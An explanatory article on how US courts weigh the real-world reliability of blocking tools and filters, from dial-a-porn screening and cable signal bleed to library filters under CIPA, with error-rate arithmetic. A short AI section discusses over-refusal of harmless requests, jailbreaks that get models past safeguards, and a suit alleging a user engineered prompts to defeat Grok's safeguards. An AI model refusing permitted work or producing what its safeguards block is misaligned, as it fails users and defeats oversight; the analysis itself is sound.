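# How courts weigh the real-world reliability of technical safeguards when judging AI restrictions

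## Least restrictive means and the two errors a filter can make

In the United States, a law that restricts speech to prevent harm must survive review under the First Amendment. People who challenge such a law often argue that a technical safeguard would prevent the harm just as well while restricting less speech. These safeguards keep harmful material from reaching people, or keep a machine from producing it. Courts heard this argument about telephone and cable blocking, then about internet filters, and it now comes up in disputes over artificial intelligence.

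In May 2026, for example, Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, software that adds realistic nudity to a picture of a person. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot and image generator, sued in July. According to MPR News (2026), xAI said in its complaint that it already prohibits users from making nude deepfakes of people without their consent. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), cited an estimate that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Both statements can be true, since a company can forbid a use and still fail to stop it. The legal test a court applies determines whether it must consider how often the company fails.

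### Three tests, and who has to prove what

The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) that a law targeting protected speech because of its content faces strict scrutiny and must be "the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling state interest". The government carries the burden of proof, which includes ruling out less restrictive alternatives. The Court said it had only once upheld a law after finding that it triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment, in a case about support for foreign terrorist organisations. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, called the test "highly rigorous but not fatal".

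Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws that regulate speech and to laws that burden speech only incidentally. Such a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government must still justify the law, but it need not have chosen the least restrictive means. In *Paxton*, the Court assumed for the sake of argument that content filters would protect children at least as well as Texas's age checks, but still upheld the age checks.

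The First Amendment does not protect some kinds of speech, such as fraud, defamation and obscenity. A law that restricts only such speech gets rational-basis review, and courts uphold it if "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" could justify it. The challenger must show that no such facts are conceivable, so proof that a filter works well is almost no help.

The choice of test can decide a case before the court examines any filter. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* recounts how three courts applied three different tests to the Texas law. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the state, partly because parents could install filtering software. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and found that the law passed easily. The Supreme Court then chose intermediate scrutiny. The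 legal weight of the filters changed from court to court far more than what was known about how well they worked.

### What "at least as effective" compares

Courts consider the reliability of safeguards when they apply strict scrutiny. *United States v. Playboy* (2000) required legislatures to use a less restrictive alternative if one would serve their purpose. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), its main decision on internet filters, the Supreme Court held that a restriction is unacceptable if less restrictive alternatives would be "at least as effective", and it required the government to prove that they would not be.

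Under the least restrictive means test, a safeguard need not be perfect, because the court compares it with the statute. Statutes are imperfect too, since some offenders live abroad, some ignore the law, and some users get around its barriers. A filter that misses a fifth of the harmful material is more effective than a criminal law that misses half. But a judge cannot tell which is more effective without evidence about both, and because the government carries the burden of proof, a gap in that evidence counts against the law.

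The *Ashcroft* majority and dissent disagreed about how to compare the statute with filters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the statute alone would keep 60 of every 100 harmful items away from children, filters alone would keep away 80, and the two together would keep away 90. The majority would compare 80 with 60 and favor filters. The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argued for comparing 90 with 80, because filters exist with or without the statute. On that view, the statute keeps away ten more items, and the question is whether that justifies the loss of speech. Justice Stephen Breyer argued much the same in his dissent. The majority answered that nearly every restriction adds something to what already exists, so a test based on added protection could justify any restriction.

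Volokh has the stronger argument on the arithmetic. He claimed only that the Court had described a sacrifice as if nothing were lost, not that this settles the case for the statute. Either comparison requires someone to measure how well the filter works, because the more it misses, the more a statute could add.

An alternative has to be less restrictive as well as effective, and a filter that blocks a great deal of lawful material also restricts speech. That restriction differs from a criminal penalty, especially where a parent can switch the filter off, but it still belongs in the comparison.

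### Facial challenges and preliminary injunctions

How a challenger frames its lawsuit affects whose safeguard matters. A company can challenge a law as applied to its own product, or it can bring a facial challenge, which claims that the law is invalid in general. Facial challenges are hard to win. Under *Paxton*, a First Amendment facial challenge requires that the law's unconstitutional applications be "substantially disproportionate to the statute's lawful sweep". In the xAI case, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office invoked this standard, arguing that xAI had effectively conceded that the ban has substantial constitutional applications. Even if a company's tests show that its own filter works well, they may prove very little about a law that also covers rival tools with no filter.

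A preliminary injunction is a court order that suspends a law while the case against it continues. The challenger generally has to show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm (harm that a later judgment could not undo), and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour an order. The side that has the burden of proof on the merits at trial also has it at this stage, so in *Ashcroft* the government had to show that it was likely to meet strict scrutiny.

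Both *Ashcroft* and *Paxton* reached the Supreme Court on preliminary injunctions, and the factual record in *Ashcroft* was by then more than five years old, a long time for software. A judge can also rule on a request for a preliminary injunction without considering the safeguard. AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, reports that the trial judge in the Minnesota case refused an injunction in September 2026, mainly because xAI had sued late and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. An appeals court put the law on hold the next month, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026).

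### Overblocking and underblocking

When a court does evaluate the safeguard, it needs to know about two kinds of error. *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* (Resnick, Hansen and Richardson, 2004) defines underblocking as letting through content that the filter should have stopped, and overblocking as stopping content that it should have let through. Early web filters matched strings of letters and ignored their context, so they overblocked content containing phrases such as "Middlesex County" and "breast cancer" (Heins, Cho and Feldman, *Internet Filters*, 2006).

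Every item that passes through a filter lands in one of four cells:

| | The filter blocks it | The filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item | A: correct block | B: underblocking (false negative) |
| Lawful item | C: overblocking (false positive) | D: correct pass |

Someone has to decide which row an item belongs in, and others can dispute that decision. Heins and her co-authors point out that no filter can make the legal judgment that a picture is obscene, because the definition depends partly on local community standards. A tester who sorts pages into "pornography" and "other" is making a distinction similar to the legal one, but not identical to it.

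Three measures come out of the table:

- Miss rate, the share of harmful items that the filter lets through: B ÷ (A + B)
- Overblocking rate, the share of lawful items that the filter blocks: C ÷ (C + D)
- Wrongful share of blocks, the share of blocked items that were lawful: C ÷ (A + C)

Names for these error rates vary by field. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), a paper on AI filters, uses "missed-attack rate" for the miss rate and "benign pass rate" for one minus the overblocking rate. The anti-filtering group Peacefire used "error rate" for the share of blocks that were wrongful. To interpret an error rate in a court record, a reader first needs to know its denominator.

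### Why rare harm changes the picture

A hypothetical filter catches 90 per cent of harmful items and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of lawful ones. It screens two collections of 10,000 items. Harmful items are rare in the first and make up half of the second.

| | Harmful items rare | Harmful items common |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 100 | 5,000 |
| Lawful items | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| A: harmful, blocked | 90 | 4,500 |
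| B: harmful, let through | 10 | 500 |
| C: lawful, blocked | 198 | 100 |
| D: lawful, let through | 9,702 | 4,900 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Overblocking rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrongful share of blocks | 69% | 2% |

The filter is identical in both columns. In the left one, more than two thirds of what it blocks is lawful, simply because there is so much lawful material for a 2 per cent error to work on. If *p* is the proportion of items that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *o* the overblocking rate, then:

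Wrongful share of blocks = *o*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*o*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*]

As *p* shrinks towards zero, the wrongful share rises towards 100 per cent for any filter that overblocks at all. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect.

In Peacefire's *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs*, a filter called SurfWatch blocked 51 of the first 1,000 working .com sites that the group tried, and 42 of the 51 were not pornographic. Peacefire reported an error rate of 82 per cent, which is the share of blocked sites that were blocked by mistake. The same 42 mistakes are roughly 4 per cent of all the non-pornographic sites in the sample. Philip Stark, the statistician who designed a filter study for the government in the *Ashcroft* litigation, estimates in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering* that about 1.1 per cent of the pages in two search indexes were adult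 material. At that rate, the strictest filter in the study would have blocked 22 or 23 clean pages for each adult page it caught.

Both measures are legitimate, but they are useful to different people. The overblocking rate tells a publisher the chance that a filter will block a given lawful page, while a reader who has just been blocked can use the wrongful share to judge how likely it is that the block was a mistake. An advocate can cite whichever figure helps, and a judge who sees only one cannot calculate the other without knowing what proportion of the material is harmful.

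A single "accuracy" figure is worse than either, because it mixes the two errors together. *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (2005), published in the trade journal Virus Bulletin, compares two spam filters that each sort 99.27 per cent of messages correctly, but one loses 1 in 1,000 legitimate emails and the other loses nearly 1 in 40. The figure can become absurd when harmful items are rare. In the left-hand column above, a filter that blocked nothing would be 99 per cent accurate, while the one in the table is 97.9 per cent accurate.

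### The same errors in AI systems

AI developers rely heavily on two safeguards, refusal training and classifiers. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. If the training overshoots, the model also declines harmless requests, which is called over-refusal and is the same error as overblocking. If it falls short, the model answers requests it should have declined, which is underblocking. A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or forbidden and can block the forbidden ones. It works much like a web filter, so the same four cells apply to it.

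A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes a suit in which xAI alleges that one of its users engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. The jailbreak success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed in a stated test. It measures underblocking under attack, so it depends on the testers' skill and persistence. If one attempt in a hundred works and the attempts are independent, someone who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

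Researchers also differ on what counts as a failure. *SafeStart* (2026) counts an attack as successful when a second model labels the response harmful. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a filter placed around a language model, counts a failure whenever a prompt labelled harmful gets an answer, and warns that an answer does not prove harmful compliance. A vague, useless reply to a dangerous question would therefore fail the *Jev* test but might well pass the *SafeStart* one. The *Jev* test also used 720 harmful prompts and 250 benign ones, so nearly three quarters were harmful. That mix is fine for estimating the miss rate and the overblocking rate, but it would give a far too low estimate of the share of blocks that are wrongful on any service whose users mostly ask harmless things.

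A developer who sets a classifier to block more readily can expect fewer misses and more overblocking, but this tradeoff may not appear when different models are compared. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.032). Proof that a company's model rarely refuses lawful requests is therefore almost no evidence of how often the model answers harmful ones. Under strict scrutiny, a court would want evidence of both rates.

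## Blocking tools before anyone measured them, 1989 to 2000

Between 1989 and 2000 the Supreme Court struck down three federal restrictions on sexual material, in part because a blocking tool might protect children while restricting adults less. The justices had no measurements of how often any of the tools missed material they were meant to block or blocked material they should have let through. All three laws covered "indecent" material, meaning sexual material that is not obscene and that adults have a constitutional right to see and hear.

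### Telephone messages and the few who would get through

In the 1980s, "dial-a-porn" companies charged callers to hear recorded sexual messages. The service in New York City alone took six to seven million calls a month in the six months to April 1985. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court recounted the government's efforts to keep children off these lines. A 1983 law made it a crime to send indecent commercial messages to minors, but a company had a defence if it screened callers by a method the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had approved.

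The FCC needed three attempts to settle the methods. Its first rules accepted night-time operation as a defence, and an appeals court threw that out because it cut off adults by day while a child could still pick up a telephone at night. Under the rules of 1987, a company could choose one of three methods:

- Credit cards: the caller paid by card before the message played.
- Access codes: the caller applied in writing, the company satisfied itself that the applicant was at least 18, and the code came by post.
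- Scrambling: the caller heard nothing intelligible without a descrambler, which sellers could supply only to adults.

Each method accepted a card, a code or a device as proof of age, so a child who got hold of a parent's could presumably get through. The appeals court nonetheless held in January 1988 that the rules were a "feasible and effective" way to protect minors. It told the FCC to reopen the matter if a less restrictive technology appeared. In April, Congress banned indecent commercial telephone messages to adults as well as children.

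Sable, a Los Angeles company, challenged the ban. The government argued that nothing less would work, since enterprising youngsters would evade the FCC's rules. The justices found no evidence of how many would do so, and remarked that there could be none because no one had tested the rules over time. Members of Congress had asserted that minors would still get through, without estimating how often. The most specific testimony undercut the government's argument. At a 1987 hearing, a federal prosecutor said that access codes and screening would come close to eliminating calls from minors. When a congressman pressed him on whether they were foolproof, he replied, "Not absolutely foolproof." His testimony was an informed forecast, and the Court had no better evidence.

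Justice Byron White wrote for the Court that "for all we know from this record," the technology would be "extremely effective" and only a few of the most determined young people would defeat it. If so, the ban denied lawful speech to every adult to keep it from those few. White acknowledged that there might be no fail-safe method, but the government still lost because it had to justify the ban and could not show that many young people would get past the technology.

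No justice disagreed with that result, but Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that it rested heavily on judgement. He showed that the Court could also have concluded that, because some young people would get through, the FCC's approach was inadequate and the ban was narrowly tailored. The result depended on how many children a judge was prepared to let through, and Scalia thought that number should depend partly on what they would hear. In his view, if the law classes less material as obscene, more hard-core pornography remains in the "indecent" category, and a tighter barrier becomes more reasonable. He agreed that too few children would get round the FCC's rules to justify a total ban, but neither he nor the majority said how many would be enough.

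Scalia was more candid about what the Court had done. Whether a few evaders matter legally depends on how much harm each evasion does, so the same rate of evasion may be tolerable for a crude recording but not for something that does grave harm.

He also thought the ban would have been valid if the alternatives really were unworkable, even if Congress had no data on them when it voted. On that view, a government could pass a law first and prove in court later that the safeguards fail.

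### Parental software and a prediction

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to knowingly send indecent messages to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material online where minors could reach it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), library groups, online services and others sued. They pointed to software that parents could install at home, whereas the rules in Sable had made the company that sold the messages do the screening.

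Three federal judges in Philadelphia heard the evidence and issued detailed findings, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has published. Many of their findings about filters described the products on the market. Cyber Patrol had been on sale since August 1995, at $49.95. Its maker employed people to look for objectionable sites, and its blocking list, which was updated weekly, held about 7,000 sites in twelve categories. More than 12,000 shops sold a rival, SurfWatch. America Online and other services gave their members free parental controls.

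The judges also described the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS), a labelling standard that would let outside groups rate websites and let parents choose whose ratings to trust. Software that followed the standard would at first block every unrated site. Until raters had rated most of the web, that default would have wrongly blocked a huge number of sites, but the judges did not try to estimate how many.

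The judges did record a clear case of underblocking. The software could screen for suggestive words and known sites, but it could not detect an explicit image without suggestive text nearby unless someone already knew about the site. They concluded that, "despite its limitations", the existing software suggested that a "reasonably effective method" for parents would "soon be widely available". This was partly a judgement about the software available in 1996 and partly a prediction. The ACLU, one of the challengers, had sought a stronger finding in its proposed findings, that existing methods "can be highly effective".

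Neither side had much reason to count the filters' mistakes. The challengers needed the software to look effective. According to a hearing transcript published by EPIC, a privacy group, one of their witnesses was the president of the company that made SurfWatch. The government was unlikely to criticize a product that helped parents. Susan Roberts observes in *Redrawing the Battle Lines in the War Against Smut* that both sides applauded filtering software in principle. Most of the trial court's findings, on filters and everything else, rested on facts the parties had agreed on.

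When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress could not restrict what adults say to one another if a milder measure would be "at least as effective", a phrase the *Ashcroft* majority later took up. In support, he quoted the finding about parental software, including its prediction. The finding helped to show that the government had not explained why a milder measure would fail. Stevens also relied on the law's exceptional breadth and on the fact that Congress had made no detailed findings and held no hearings on the law's particular problems.

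Stevens was stricter about technology that the government wanted to rely on. The government suggested that speakers could avoid prosecution by "tagging" indecent material so that parents' software could block it. Stevens replied that the software did not yet exist, and that even if it did, a speaker could not know whether the recipient was using it. For commercial sites that demanded a credit card or adult password, he noted that the government had no evidence that the checks stopped minors from posing as adults. He agreed with the trial judges that "unproven future technology" could not save the law.

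The Court therefore counted a forecast about filters against the statute but would not count a forecast about tags in its favour. The burden of proof explains most of this. A speaker who relied on tags risked prison if the software never arrived, whereas the filters were needed only as evidence that the government had not ruled out an alternative. It is harder to explain why the Court worried about whether parents would switch on software that read tags but did not ask how many had switched on Cyber Patrol. The trial judges had little evidence on that question. They found, for instance, that people had downloaded more than 10,000 demonstration copies since January 1996, at a time when about 40 million people used the internet.

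Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1997), in a separate opinion that Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined, wrote that effective screening by users would require an agreed tag, programs that recognised it, and programs that were "widely available—and widely used". None of these conditions held in 1997. She still voted to strike down most of the law, because online speakers then had no dependable way to keep children out while letting adults in. On her reasoning, better age checks on websites might one day make a similar law constitutional. Technical progress could therefore help either side, because good filters for parents weaken the case for a restriction, while good age checks reduce the burden of a restriction on adults.

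### Signal bleed and a blocking service that few people requested

*United States v. Playboy* (2000) supplied a figure that *Reno* had lacked, for how widely a blocking tool was used. Cable operators scrambled premium channels so that only paying households would get them clearly, but the scrambling was often poor. The most basic method made the picture jump and roll, but viewers could still make out images at times, and the sound was untouched. Because of this leakage, called signal bleed, a child could hear, and sometimes see, a pornographic channel that the family had never bought.

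The Department of Justice's *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* brief (1999) describes how Congress addressed the problem in two sections of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Section 505 required operators to fully scramble the sound and picture of sexual channels or show those channels only when few children would be watching, which the FCC set as 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Section 504 let subscribers have any channel blocked at home for free on request. Most operators could not afford full scrambling across their systems and chose the night hours. Since 30 to 50 per cent of the viewing of adult programming took place before 10 p.m., their choice cut off a considerable amount of lawful speech.

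A court order suspended section 505 for 14 months while section 504, the milder law, was in force. During this period, which was close to a field trial of section 504, operators gave blocking devices to fewer than 0.5 per cent of subscribers. If that rate held across the roughly 62 million American households with cable, fewer than 310,000 had one.

The three trial judges thought the figure was "equally consistent" with two explanations. Section 504 might not have worked because parents had never heard of it, or it might have worked well enough, and few parents requested blocking because signal bleed did not much trouble them. The judges held that section 504 would be an effective and less restrictive alternative if it were better publicised, with notices in monthly bills and advertisements on other channels, and if parents could get a channel blocked with a single telephone call.

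The Supreme Court agreed, 5–4, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in *Supreme Court strikes down restrictive cable law* (2000). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote, as quoted in Next TV's *Court Gives Cable-Porn Law the Boot*, that "targeted blocking is less restrictive than banning" and that the government may not ban speech where such blocking is feasible and effective. Low demand for blocking did not prove it ineffective. Two explanations for the low demand were equally plausible, so the Court ruled for the speaker. The government had the burden of proof, and it had shown neither that signal bleed was a widespread problem nor that parents who knew about free blocking would fail to ask for it. Kennedy also refused to presume that informed parents would do nothing, and he did not require the alternative to work perfectly every time.

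In its brief, the Department of Justice had tried to supply evidence on this by citing studies of what happens when a company changes the default. Median take-up of a telephone maintenance plan was 44 per cent when customers had to ask for it and 80.5 per cent when they had to refuse it. Canadian cable companies reported take-up of about 25 per cent for new channels sold in the ordinary way and 60 to 70 per cent when customers had to opt out. These figures concern shopping, not child safety, but they support the claim that many people accept the default. Some parents who did ask for blocking had to telephone repeatedly, and operators had a reason to discourage requests because they paid for the devices.

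The government also argued that the alternative could cost operators too much. The trial court had found that supplying blocking devices to 3 per cent of an operator's customers would use up all its revenue from sexual channels, or to 6 per cent if it spread the cost over five years. Wider publicity might push requests past that level, and operators would then drop the channels, which would silence Playboy more thoroughly than section 505 did. If hardly anyone requested a device, the alternative would fail. The government's arithmetic was sound, but nobody knew how much publicity would raise demand.

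Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had confused a parent's right to block with protection of the child. He argued that a device parents must request does not help a child whose parents are out, do not know what is on, or do not know that they can ask, whereas Section 505 protected those children by default. Kennedy answered that even if the government had an interest in standing in for informed parents who were able to act, that interest was too weak to justify so wide a restriction.

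### Capability and uptake

Breyer and Kennedy were arguing about two different properties of a safeguard. Its capability is how much harmful material it stops when it is on, and its uptake is the share of people who turn it on. If exposure is the same in every home, the share of harmful material stopped across all of them is roughly

capability × uptake

A perfect cable blocker used in 0.5 per cent of homes stops 0.5 per cent of the exposure. One that misses 40 per cent of the material but is on by default in 90 per cent of homes stops 54 per cent. A bench test would wrongly rank the first blocker higher.

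The two justices disagreed, on law as much as fact, about which homes belonged in the calculation. The 0.5 per cent was a share of all subscribers, including people with no children and people whose systems did not leak. If the purpose is to help parents who object to the channel, only those parents' homes matter, and uptake there may have been much higher. If the purpose is to protect children whatever their parents do, every home with a child and a leaking signal counts, including those where the parents knew about the leak and did not care. Nobody had produced a figure for either group.

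Congress had already found one way to deal with weak uptake, which was to make blocking the default. It passed the Helms Amendment of 1989, which Aldisert, a federal appeals judge, described as a response to *Sable*. The amendment required telephone companies that billed for calls to pornographic services to block those calls unless the subscriber asked in writing for access. Adults could therefore still use the services, but children were blocked even if their parents did nothing.

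### What the Court accepted as proof

The alternatives in these cases were available only in a loose sense. The FCC's telephone rules had an appeals court's approval but no track record. Parental software was on sale in 1996, but the court that found in its favour was anticipating better and more widely available products. Free cable blocking was already a legal right, but the version the trial judges endorsed depended on a publicity campaign that nobody had run. In each case, a plausible safeguard was enough if people could get it or would soon be able to. The challenger did not have to produce an error rate. In *Playboy*, the government might have won with a survey showing that signal bleed was common and that parents who knew about section 504 still did not use it.

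None of the three records contained a count of lawful material blocked by mistake, either. There was little to count for telephone codes and cable boxes, since each shut off a whole service that the household did not want. But Cyber Patrol's staff had compiled its list by judging about 7,000 websites one by one. Most families who used the list would never see what was on it, and no one had checked how often the staff were wrong.

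## Library filters: overblocking measured at trial, 2001 to 2003

Filters' mistakes came under close examination in 2001, after Congress made filters a condition of federal money for public libraries. The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), passed in December 2000, covered two kinds of aid. The E-rate cut a library's internet bill by 20 to 90 per cent, with the largest discounts for the poorest areas, and a separate programme gave grants for library technology. *Brief for the United States*, by the government's lawyers Olson, McCallum and colleagues, puts the discounts at $58.5 million in the year to June 2002 and the grants at more than $149 million.

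To qualify, a library had to run a "technology protection measure", in practice a filter, on every computer with internet access, including staff-only computers. The filter had to guard against images that were obscene or child pornography and, for users under 17, images "harmful to minors". Librarians could switch it off for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes", but a library with E-rate discounts could do so only for adults.

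In the cases about telephones, home computers and cable boxes, challengers had offered a blocking tool as a milder alternative to a law. Under CIPA the tool was the restriction, and every lawful page it blocked by mistake was a loss of speech that needed justification. The American Library Association, local libraries, patrons and website publishers sued, some of them represented by the ACLU. In the case against the Communications Decency Act, the ACLU had wanted a finding that parents' blocking tools could be highly effective. Now its lawyers and their allies, Presser, Sobel and colleagues, called the programs "ineffective" in *Brief of Appellees Multnomah County Public Library, et al*. The two positions are partly compatible, since a parent who buys a filter accepts its mistakes for one household, while CIPA imposed them on adults who had not chosen the filter. The claims about effectiveness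 are harder to reconcile, because software that let pornography through in a library would presumably do the same at home.

Congress may attach conditions to federal funding, but it may not pay a state or local body to violate the Constitution. Three federal judges in Philadelphia therefore had to decide whether filtering by a public library would violate its patrons' rights. The government argued that this facial challenge must fail if even one library could comply lawfully. The judges assumed this standard was correct, so the challengers had to show that every usable filter overblocked.

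### How the companies built their lists

*American Library Association v. United States* (Becker, 2002), the judges' opinion after an eight-day trial with 20 witnesses, describes four filtering products: Cyber Patrol, N2H2's Bess, SmartFilter and Websense. Each checked the address a user requested against a list. The three companies that gave depositions had lists of 200,000 to 600,000 addresses in 30 to 40 categories, and the library chose which categories to block. The lists were trade secrets. A librarian could test one address at a time but could not read the whole list, and the companies did not generally notify the owners of sites they blocked.

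A company first "harvested" the addresses of sites likely to contain sexual content. It used search engines, web directories, newly registered names and its customers' logs, then ran software that followed links from the pages it had found. Search engines had indexed only about half the pages they could in theory reach. CIPA concerned only images, but search engines searched only text, so they could not find a page of explicit pictures without words. Following links brought diminishing returns. In the judges' example, the first 1,000 starting sites might lead to 500 new adult sites, and the next 1,000 might lead to only 250 more.

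The company then sorted what it had harvested. Software scored each page by its words, with weights learned from documents that people had already classified, and human reviewers checked some or all of the results. The companies employed between eight and a few dozen reviewers. One company's queue took in 10,000 to 30,000 pages a day, at most 2 per cent of the 1.5 million pages that the web gained daily. To cover more ground, the companies took shortcuts:

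- They labelled whole sites at once. N2H2 classed all of Salon.com, a news and culture magazine, as "Sex, Profanity" because it ran a regular column about sex.
- They blocked numeric addresses, which many unrelated sites could share.
- They blocked translation services and search engines' stored copies of pages, because people could use them to get round the filter.
- They rarely looked again at a page they had labelled, even though pages changed and addresses passed to new owners.

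The judges concluded from this that there was an inherent trade-off between overblocking and underblocking. A filter that blocks every page containing the word "sex" misses little pornography but blocks a great deal of lawful material. Narrowing the search to "free pictures of people having sex" blocks fewer lawful pages but misses far more pornography. Human review did not solve the problem, because a company that stopped taking shortcuts would leave most of the web unexamined.

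This trade-off applies only to a given method at a given level of quality. A better classifier can make fewer errors of both kinds, so the trade-off alone does not prove that every possible filter must overblock. To reach that conclusion, the judges also relied on a forecast that image recognition was unlikely to improve much in the near future. They added that no "presently conceivable technology" could decide whether a picture met the legal definition of obscenity. Better image recognition could make the forecast out of date, but it would not remove the need for that legal judgement.

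### The expert studies

Four witnesses tried to measure the filters' error rates, and two assembled their own test sites. Chris Hunter, a graduate student who testified for the challengers, used 50 random pages from a search engine, 50 from searches for terms such as "hotmail" and "MP3", and 100 from sites on mostly contentious subjects. Chris Lemmons, a government expert from a testing laboratory, searched for explicit phrases to collect 197 sites that filters ought to block, and for terms such as "breast feeding" and "safe sex" to find sites that filters might block by mistake. The judges gave both studies little weight because neither sample was random or necessarily similar to what library patrons visit.

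The judges preferred two studies based on libraries' own records. Cory Finnell, a consultant hired by the government, and three assistants checked every site that filters had blocked at three libraries during set periods. David Biek, head librarian at Tacoma's main branch, checked a random sample of 786 of the 3,733 blocks recorded there in one month.

| Study | Filter and library | Blocks checked | Share judged wrongful (95% interval) |
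|---|---|---|---|
| Finnell | Cyber Patrol, Tacoma, August 2001 | 836 sites | 6.34% (4.69–7.99) |
| Finnell | Websense, Westerville, 1–3 October 2001 | 185 sites | 14.59% (9.51–19.68) |
| Finnell | N2H2, Greenville, 2–15 August 2001 | 1,607 sites | 5.41% (4.33–6.55) |
| Biek | Cyber Patrol, Tacoma, October 2000 | 786 addresses | 2% by the company's categories, 4% by the library's policy |

The judges called these percentages rates of overblocking, but they are wrongful shares of blocks.

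Biek's overblocking rate doubled when he changed the definition of a correct block, even though the filter and the addresses stayed the same. CIPA's definitions for adults were narrower than either of his, because most nudity is neither obscene nor child pornography. All the figures in the table are therefore too low by the statute's standard.

Neither man had saved copies of the pages. When the challengers' lawyers showed Finnell harmless sites that he had marked as correctly blocked, he said the sites must have changed, which nobody could check. Finnell's rate for Cyber Patrol at Tacoma was also about three times Biek's.

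The judges treated the wrongful share of blocks, 6 to 15 per cent, as a minimum, but two of their reasons are weak. They thought patrons who knew about the filter would avoid borderline sites, but those patrons would presumably avoid plain pornography too, and fewer correct blocks would raise the wrongful share. The judges also objected that Finnell had counted repeated requests for a site as one block, which reduced 2,812 blocked requests at Tacoma to 895 sites. His method does hide how often the filter blocked people, but it also merged repeated requests for pornographic sites, so it could have raised or lowered the percentage. The mismatch with CIPA's definitions is a much better reason to think the figures are too low.

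Finnell also measured underblocking, by sampling sites that the filters had let through. He found that 1 of 159 sites at Westerville (0.6 per cent) and 3 of 254 at Greenville (1.2 per cent) should have been blocked. The judges rejected these figures as miss rates because he had divided the misses by all the sites the filter passed, most of them harmless, instead of by all the sites it should have blocked. In their example, a filter checks 1,010 sites, ten of them pornographic, and lets two of the ten through. Its miss rate is 20 per cent, but Finnell's method would give 0.2 per cent.

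For the challengers' main study, Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard student, looked directly for wrongly blocked pages. He collected more than 500,000 addresses, largely from parts of the Yahoo directory that had nothing to do with sex, such as "Government". He ran them through all four filters between February and October 2001 and found 6,777 that at least one filter blocked. Joseph Janes, a professor of library science, then drew a random sample from almost the whole list of blocked pages, and 16 reviewers judged whether a librarian might send a patron to each site. Of the 699 sites they finished, 474 (67.8 per cent) qualified, 165 did not, and 60 had disappeared. Janes estimated that between 4,403 and 4,783 of the pages on the list were useful.

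The government pointed out that the procedure favoured finding errors. Two votes in a site's favour were enough to count it as wrongly blocked, while a site with a vote against it got another review. The test also measured a site's usefulness to a library rather than its legality. The judges accepted some of this criticism but still found that the list contained at least a few thousand mistakes. Since Edelman had tested only about one in 4,000 of the web's indexable pages, they concluded that each filter wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands of pages.

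Later changes to Cyber Patrol supported Edelman's findings. He published his list in October 2001, and an employee of Cyber Patrol's maker visited the page. When Edelman tested again early in 2002, Cyber Patrol had unblocked almost 93 per cent of the pages it had previously blocked. The judges inferred that the company had recognised 6,302 errors, which is 93 per cent of all 6,777 pages on the list. They appear to have used the wrong denominator, because the list combined pages blocked by four products and the 93 per cent applied only to those blocked by Cyber Patrol.

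Many of the errors were absurd. Cyber Patrol classed a Christian orphanage in Honduras as "Adult/Sexually Explicit", and N2H2 classed a site promoting federalism in Uganda as pornography. Websense put a Louisiana cancer centre under "Sex". All four filters blocked a page about bad breath and the home page of a Sydney university's football club. These examples prove that filters make indefensible mistakes, but not how often.

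### The dispute over denominators

When the case reached the Supreme Court, the government used the challengers' evidence to support its own argument. Olson and colleagues divided Janes's estimate of about 4,400 to 4,800 useful pages that were blocked by the 500,000 pages Edelman had tested, and got a rate below 1 per cent. Janes had divided the same estimate by the number of pages blocked and got 68 per cent.

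| Claim | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 per cent (the government) | Useful pages that at least one of four filters blocked | About 500,000 pages tested |
| 68 per cent (Janes) | The same pages | 6,775 blocked pages on Edelman's list |
| 6 to 15 per cent (the trial judges) | Sites wrongly blocked at three libraries | All the sites checked that the filters had blocked there |
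| "Millions of times" (the challengers) | Wrongful blocks expected across the country | None |

The government argued that its percentage was the relevant one, since patrons search the whole web, not just the blocked part. It cited a 2002 study in the medical journal JAMA, in which N2H2 on its least restrictive setting blocked 1.4 per cent of health sites. It also pointed to Biek's testimony that none of the first 50 results for "breast cancer" was blocked.

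The government's denominator was better for judging how filters affect an ordinary patron. The 68 per cent comes from a list that Edelman designed to catch mistakes, so it is weak evidence about a filter's usual blocks. But the figure of under 1 per cent doesn't estimate the rate for the whole web, because Edelman's addresses were not a random sample. (Philip Stark's later study for the government drew on search indexes.) Patrons don't visit pages at random either. Someone reading about sexual health views more pages that are hard for a filter to classify than someone looking up train times, and an average over the whole web hides this difference.

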